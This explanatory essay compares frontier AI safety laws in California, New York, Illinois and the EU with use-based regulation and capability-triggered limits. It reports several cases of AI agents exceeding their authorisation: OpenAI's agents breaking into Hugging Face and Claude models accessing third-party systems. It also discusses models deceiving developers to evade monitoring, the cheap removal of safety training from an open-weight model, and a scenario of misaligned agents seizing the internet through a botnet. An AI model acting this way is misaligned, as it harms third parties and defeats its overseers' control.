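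The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it gives the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's duties some other way.

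| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
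| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Separate EU law |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Most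 of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Safety frameworks and publication

Large developers in California must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, reduces the risk, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and the precautions. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's statute uses the word "approaches". Illinois uses California's wording.

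Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, all three AI laws penalise a large developer that breaks its own plan. If a company has promised never to release a model that fails a certain safety test, the state can enforce that promise, which is a capability limit the company chose for itself.

However, the company can also rewrite the promise, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could drop an inconvenient commitment the week before a release and explain the change afterwards. Precise frameworks are also easier to breach than vague ones, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments.

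Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model on or before the day of release. Smaller frontier developers have to include little beyond contact details, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

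Under the EU's Code, signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. European officials therefore see more than American officials do, though the European public may see less than the American public.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a large developer assesses risk by the method in its own framework. It publishes a report only when it releases a model, and none of the three laws counts internal use as release. For models it uses internally, the developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months. California lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule", while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the new schedule.

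These summaries are useful only to officials who can interpret them. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, while New York is setting up a specialist office inside its Department of Financial Services, with power to add reporting requirements by regulation. For the federal government, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a similar package of transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection for AI that automates AI research. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that the government can interpret what companies send.

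The American laws require very little mitigation. A developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risk and then do what it has described, but no official judges whether the precautions are good enough. The AI Act, by contrast, makes mitigation itself a duty. Signatories to the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge that it meets them, although the AI Office can question both the criteria and the judgement. This comes close to a capability limit, since a company that judges the risk unacceptable has to stop or fix the problem.

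### Incident reports

A "critical safety incident" in the three states is one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

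The first three items require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes, or had caused catastrophic damage. This is a serious gap in a policy meant to generate evidence, because near misses are far more common than disasters and offer many of the same lessons. The EU's Code does better here because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

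All three states keep individual reports confidential and publish an annual anonymised summary. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The public evidence these laws are supposed to produce has therefore barely begun to appear.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

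The protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

Insiders can know things that no published framework reveals. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A duty to publish risk assessments would not necessarily have exposed this, because it does not cover how managers respond to warnings.

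### Outside audits

California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois is the first state to require an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between the developer and the auditor, and any payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

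Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from transparency to verification, which is the "verify" half of the California approach. But the auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. Under the EU's Code, qualified outsiders evaluate the model itself, which is closer to a safety test. Signatories can skip this evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one.

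The second exception reflects a shortage of both methods and assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed federal framework, objects that the framework's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. There is also no established body of certified assessors. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to prepare, and a legal requirement creates paying customers for them. A badly run early audit could still do harm if people took it as proof of safety.

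### What California dropped from SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, so that objection doesn't explain the difference between the two bills. They differ more in what they require of companies above the threshold.

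SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training and operation of the model and of every copy under the developer's control. SB 53 contains no such requirement. A shutdown duty does not limit a model's capabilities, so it belongs with developer duties. Capability limits still depend on it, because an order to stop a dangerous model accomplishes little if nobody has prepared a way to stop it. No preparation would be enough to stop copies running on weights that outsiders have already downloaded.

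SB 1047's more important requirement was a duty of reasonable care. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed such a risk. Courts, not companies, would have decided what was reasonable. If no available precaution could make a model safe enough, releasing it would have been illegal, even if the developer described the danger honestly. In practice, the duty would have limited what companies could release, although it didn't specify any capability or amount of compute.

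New York made the same change. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie (2025). The final act omits this ban and lowers the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Hochul justified the changes by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

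Her complaint has some merit. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know in advance if that is legal, and the phrase "unreasonable risk" gives it little guidance when experts disagree about the risk by orders of magnitude. But courts apply equally vague standards to surgeons and bridge builders. They can do so because those professions have established practices to compare a defendant's conduct with, whereas frontier AI has few. If frameworks, incident reports and audits create such practices, they will make a duty of reasonable care easier to enforce, so a supporter of SB 53 could consistently favour restoring that duty later. California's legislators left room for this in the act's findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", something the act does not require, and that weaker models or smaller companies may need further legislation.

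New York and Illinois still require large developers to register or file documents, and forbid them to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

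The third loss was mandatory audits, which SB 1047 would have required every year from 2026. They have already returned in Illinois, where no one in the state's House voted against them. They were easier to revive than the duty of reasonable care, probably because an audit leaves the decision to release with the company. The Illinois audit also covers less than California's would have, because California's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care.

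### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed disclosures by three of the companies that their models had reached systems beyond their test environments, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorisation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

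1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

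As written, the Accord's terms are more demanding than American statutes. No state law requires a board committee of this kind. The Accord's outside assessor examines whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has met its paperwork requirements and followed its own plan. The Accord also covers training, which SB 53 covers only through the company's framework.

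The Accord creates no legal requirements, however. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The published terms set no fine for a company that skips the outside assessment. They also do not require the company to publish the results or protect an employee who reveals that the controls failed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

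State law could give parts of the Accord some legal force. If a company copied the four layers into its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them. Even without that, the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord could face a penalty in California. The EU's Code is similarly a voluntary document backed by a binding law. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but signed the Accord.

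Voluntary arrangements also leave the government's conduct unregulated. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, and the framework's contents are confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues that the president has taken control of model releases through the equivalent of a licensing system, without explicit authority from Congress. If that is right, companies face something like a limit without the protections a statute would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

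### Disclosing a danger and proceeding

If a developer finds that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards sometimes fail to prevent this, SB 53 still lets it release the model the same day, provided it summarises the finding and describes its precautions. The state can seek a penalty only if the summary is missing or misleading, or if the release breaks the developer's own framework. The developer may also redact the most alarming details on grounds of public safety. People who want limits object that such a law regulates paperwork without reducing the danger.

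Supporters of duties reply that disclosure exposes developers to liability. Someone who sues after an attack must usually show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a published risk assessment makes that much easier. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. Disclosure also gives legislatures evidence. A legislature that reads the same warning from several developers has grounds it now lacks for limiting capabilities. Finally, disclosure lets customers, insurers, investors and employees put pressure on developers over risks they would otherwise not know about.

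The argument from evidence is the most persuasive of the three, provided that officials can read the reports and the evidence arrives before the harm. Liability works less well, because courts award damages after the event and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. It can also discourage thorough testing, since a written finding may later help a plaintiff. A duty to assess risk doesn't fully prevent this if the company chooses the method.

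The pressure that disclosure puts on developers depends on how outsiders respond. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its public share offering warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The same document set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A warning that severe would sink most companies' share offerings, but investors in frontier AI have heard such warnings for years and still fund the companies that give them.

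## The case for regulating uses and harms and leaving development free

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code place duties on a developer before its model has hurt anyone. Supporters of use rules would instead let companies train and release any model. Prosecutors and courts would act when someone uses AI to commit a crime or when an AI product injures its user.

The fullest account of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies slowly and under human control. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan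 and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They think its benefits and risks both arise mainly when people use it, so they want governments to concentrate on how it is used.

### Ability, context and foresight

Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. The criminal asks a model to collect what staff have posted online, pick a target and write a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The steps are connected only in the criminal's own code, which the model has no access to. A developer therefore can't block the criminal's requests without also blocking the marketers'. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

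This argument works best for crimes made up of ordinary tasks. A request to break into a well-protected system reveals more about the user's intent, although security professionals make such requests too. Developers can train a model to refuse most of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers also struggle to predict how their products will fail. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its internal tests suggested high accuracy. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on doctors' existing diagnoses. If a company can't foresee how a tool with one purpose will fail, legislators probably can't foresee how a model with thousands of purposes will. Still, a trial in a few hospitals might have exposed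 the fault before the tool spread, so this example also supports more realistic testing.

The economics writer Noah Smith made a related argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Nobody knows what a model can do before training it, so he expected companies to offer assurances of safety that no one could verify. He doubted that such rules would slow AI much or do much to limit the real risks. He has since become far more worried. Smith (2026) argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a chatbot could only advise an attacker, whereas an AI agent may soon carry out much of the attack. He concedes that societies let people own cars, which can also kill, because the economic benefits are so large.

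Many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. An American employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a model made the decision, and fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster used. Sector regulators add more specific rules, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor present this response as a good way to regulate new uses as they appear. Acting after the failure was tolerable in that case because markets recover from a crash, but it would allow far more harm if the first failure were a pandemic.

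### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use it without first reorganizing a business. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), so their argument about deliberate misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

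They call this preparation resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. To defend against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

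Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match a frontier model within months. They understate the importance of advanced chips, whose concentrated supply Belfield would use to enforce regulation. But they are right that no such bottleneck remains once somebody publishes a model's weights.

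They also worry that a country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly exposed if somebody stole the weights or found a cheaper way to train. Concentration is another weakness, because a flaw in one dominant model affects every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread across the world by exploiting Microsoft Windows.

Part of the objection is about liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They give the example of US export controls on encryption software, which the government imposed because criminals might use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back those controls, and encryption became the basis of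 online banking and shopping.

Cybersecurity offers a good precedent for relying on resilience. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and people came to use them mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But the transition to a networked world was painful, and teenagers briefly brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble and accept that restricting access to the best models may help for a short time.

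The greatest weakness of their proposal is that governments have not carried it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience has been "underwhelming", because it requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies without them. Even if defenders have the advantage in theory, a hospital that has received no help does not benefit from it. Until governments act, the choice is between restriction and a resilience policy that has mostly not been implemented.

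Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to leave development entirely free either. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whether or not their view of AI is right. Supporters of developer duties agree with them on these measures, but the two sides disagree about licences, limits on open-weight models, and any rule that makes a model's developer responsible for uses it can't foresee.

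### When liability is enough

If governments set no safety rules in advance, they have to rely on liability for harm to make companies careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

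Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the conditions on payment and lawsuits into a formula. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society's total cost is:

x + p(x) × h

Now let y be the company's assets and q the probability that it faces a suit after an accident. The company's own expected cost is:

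x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A company that causes harm pays nothing unless somebody sues, and it can never pay more than it owns. The cost it expects to bear equals the cost of the harm only if a suit is certain and its assets cover the damage. Otherwise, the company has too little reason to be careful.

A chatbot might tell some users to ignore a dangerous symptom. Its developer can test it on thousands of medical questions, and so probably knows more about its errors than any legislator. A large developer could also pay for the injuries. Both facts favour liability, but the chance of a suit may be low because a patient might have got worse anyway, or might never connect the illness with the advice. Shavell notes that harm to health is often hard to trace.

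Suppose a company could prevent ten injuries that cost $500,000 each by spending $1 million on extra testing. The testing is worth $5 million to society, but if only one victim in twenty sues, the company expects to save just $250,000 in damages, so it has no financial reason to run the tests. The problem is smaller when users have a record of the conversation, when many victims can sue together, or when a consumer protection agency can bring a case for people who would never hire a lawyer.

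All of these conditions are worse for an attack that kills thousands of people. The developer knows its model, but a government may know more about the attackers and the weapons they want. Shavell extends his analysis to officials who have information that companies lack about the size of the harm, and finds that regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate it. Victims would have strong reasons to sue, but they might not be able to show how much the AI model contributed, especially if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

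The company's ability to pay is the biggest problem. Suppose an attack does $1 trillion of damage, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and a suit against it has an even chance of succeeding. A precaution that costs $200 million and lowers the probability of the attack by one in a thousand is worth $1 billion to society. It saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages, so a developer that considers only its own costs won't take the precaution. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though an insurer's assets are limited too.

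The fourth condition, running costs, favours liability in both cases, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that never hurt anyone. In the case of the attack, though, this saving is tiny compared with the damage.

Shavell's analysis supports leaving much of the chatbot case to liability, but not the mass-casualty case. In his model, officials can't see how dangerous each company is, so they set one standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Combining regulation with liability is often best, because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the minimum standard, which lets officials set it lower. But liability adds nothing to regulation where companies would pay for too little of the harm they cause.

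### The White House position

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the industry to be able to slow down in September 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser, told them to go ahead but stop asking for anything in return. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks rejected both an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

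Sacks had earlier helped write the administration's proposals to Congress, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House recommends that Congress create no new federal body to make rules for AI, and rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. States could still enforce general laws to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. They could not regulate AI development, or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

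The White House would also bar states from penalising developers when a third party breaks the law with their models. This fits poorly with Sacks's reliance on liability, because state law governs most injury claims in the United States. If Congress or the courts treated damages as a penalty, the victims of a hacker or terrorist could recover nothing from the developer under state law. In Shavell's formula, q would fall to zero for deliberate misuse, which accounts for many of the worst scenarios.

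Republicans had not agreed on the issue. Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill two days before the framework, and the law firm Alston & Bird listed developers' liability among the main differences between the bill and the framework. The EU is moving towards more liability. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. This makes claims easier to win, but it doesn't enable a company to pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

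The administration has also intervened more than its proposals would suggest. By June 2026 it had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called this ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Some companies that had wanted to be left alone now wanted formal rules. A government that writes no rules for dangerous models may still intervene when one alarms it, and companies then get little warning.

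### Whether rules on use are lighter

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can also affect developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI used in important decisions. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could cover the small choices that lead up to a larger one. Legislators proposed similar bills in at least a dozen states.

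A company that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for a single post, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement and so affects who gets the job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the company might have to do the same if it asked a language model to help write the job description. Some businesses would stop using AI, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers, so fewer employees would experiment with it. Developers would then lose customers even though they had broken no rule.

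Supporters of use rules can reply that this argument applies to only one kind of use rule. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, favours clear bans on specific kinds of misuse, which require no paperwork from honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to rules that classify whole fields as high-risk, as the EU's list does, because an insurer, for example, may use AI to decide a claim or just to read a scanned form.

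The reply is convincing for crimes such as fraud. It is weaker for unfair decisions about loans or jobs, because a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Legislators who want to prevent this have to impose some duty to check or disclose, and businesses that use AI pay for it.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

Some dangers don't come from how customers use a model. A spy could steal a valuable training method from a developer that guards it badly, and a foreign government could then build a powerful model of its own, without anyone misusing the developer's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a model that learns during training to deceive. Its users usually can't detect or fix this, and they are the victims if the model blackmails or defrauds them, so a rule on how they use it makes little sense.

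Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences against human attackers also work against a misaligned model, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done less important work well, which should expose dangerous behaviour early. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can study with AI's help. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero, and further research could settle whether it is.

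Events in 2026 weaken part of this answer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer having gradually come to trust them with important work. Hugging Face's security, the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, failed. But the damage was limited, and Hugging Face knows whom to sue. Courts could deal with incidents of that size, but a developer might not be able to pay for a much larger one.

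Use rules can also cover some of what a developer does internally, because a company that runs its own model is also a user. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use rule could apply to a developer that secretly uses its model to trade shares. Such a rule would not cover careless security or a dangerous tendency that the model acquires in training.

Britain has relied on regulating use more explicitly than most countries. Its policy is to regulate AI "at the point of use", through regulators who know their own sectors. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie supports keeping the rules on use but adding a regulator for the most powerful models, with compulsory testing before release. Britain already regulates cars in both ways, with rules on how people drive them and on how manufacturers build them.

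Part of the argument for regulating developers is efficiency. If a model must resist attempts to disable its safeguards, the government can require this once from the developer, or from thousands of businesses that lack the expertise and access to do it. A single rule for developers could therefore spare everyone else red tape. Ritchie also argues that only the developer can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children. Britain's AI Security Institute can warn a company about a danger, but can't compel it to act or even to submit a model for testing.

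Some critics reply that a regulator would make companies less willing to tell the institute about problems. Ritchie takes this seriously and would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit the information they share. Others argue that blocking a foreign model would not protect Britain from a virus made with it abroad, and would deny British scientists its help in finding a cure. Ritchie answers that such help is worth most where defence is easier than attack, and that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that powerful tools favour defenders comes mainly from software, where a defender can often fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. For biological attacks they rely on screening orders and controlling materials, so their case there depends on how well governments do both.

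## The case for duties combined with limits triggered by danger

Supporters of a combined approach would give every frontier developer duties at all times, but would limit a model only once its test results match a danger the law has described in advance. They would act earlier than Kapoor and Narayanan, who would mostly wait for harm before restricting anyone, but later than MIRI's researchers, who would forbid dangerous abilities before any model has them.

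Such a rule works in four steps:

1. The developer or an independent tester examines each new frontier model at fixed points, for example before the company starts using it internally.
2. The law names the findings that count as dangerous, such as an ability to break into well-protected systems without human help.
3. A dangerous finding obliges the developer to do something specific: add safeguards, restrict access, wait, or stop.
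4. The restriction ends when the developer meets a stated condition, such as showing that its safeguards withstand expert attack.

California's SB 53 requires a risk assessment but leaves the response to the company's own plan, while MIRI's draft treaty bans large training runs without waiting for any finding of danger. A conditional rule requires tests and imposes a limit only if they find a particular danger. It appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become, because they can still agree on what should happen if that danger appears. People who doubt that any model will ever help build a biological weapon expect the rule to require only testing, and those who think it will happen next year get a limit without having to persuade a legislature during an emergency.

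This approach depends on the tests, since a model faces no limit if its dangerous ability goes unnoticed. The wording of the trigger matters almost as much, because it determines who has the burden of proof. If an ability alone triggers the limit, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough before it can go ahead, but if the trigger is a likely catastrophe, the government must show that one is likely. When nobody can say how large the risk is, the model therefore stays blocked under the first wording but can be sold under the second.

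### Company policies as a model for law

AI companies were the first to use this design. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. OpenAI added protections when Astra reached the Critical level in its framework. Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws, as Scientific American reported, and gave it to selected partners instead.

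Under these policies the company writes the thresholds, judges its own safeguards and can change either. Toh and Jain consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They would prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems and download their weights. Users of stronger systems might have to register and prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, through an interface that records what they do. The body would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these indicated.

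If a model does badly on a safety test, the law could require tiered access, which limits who can use the model, instead of banning it. Hospitals and banks could keep using a model that finds software flaws while the general public waits for better safeguards. But tiered access works only while the developer controls the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing.

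### Pacing instead of pausing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One signatory was Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown from the pace they expect, to one "still much faster than even today's rate".

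*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht prefers this to a pause, which a country might have to end later from a worse position. But he complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. If nobody works out the details now, he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version later.

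On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

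In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with China.

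### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The outline has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

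1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
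3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A new model with significantly greater capabilities may not help improve future models until a waiting period has passed.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

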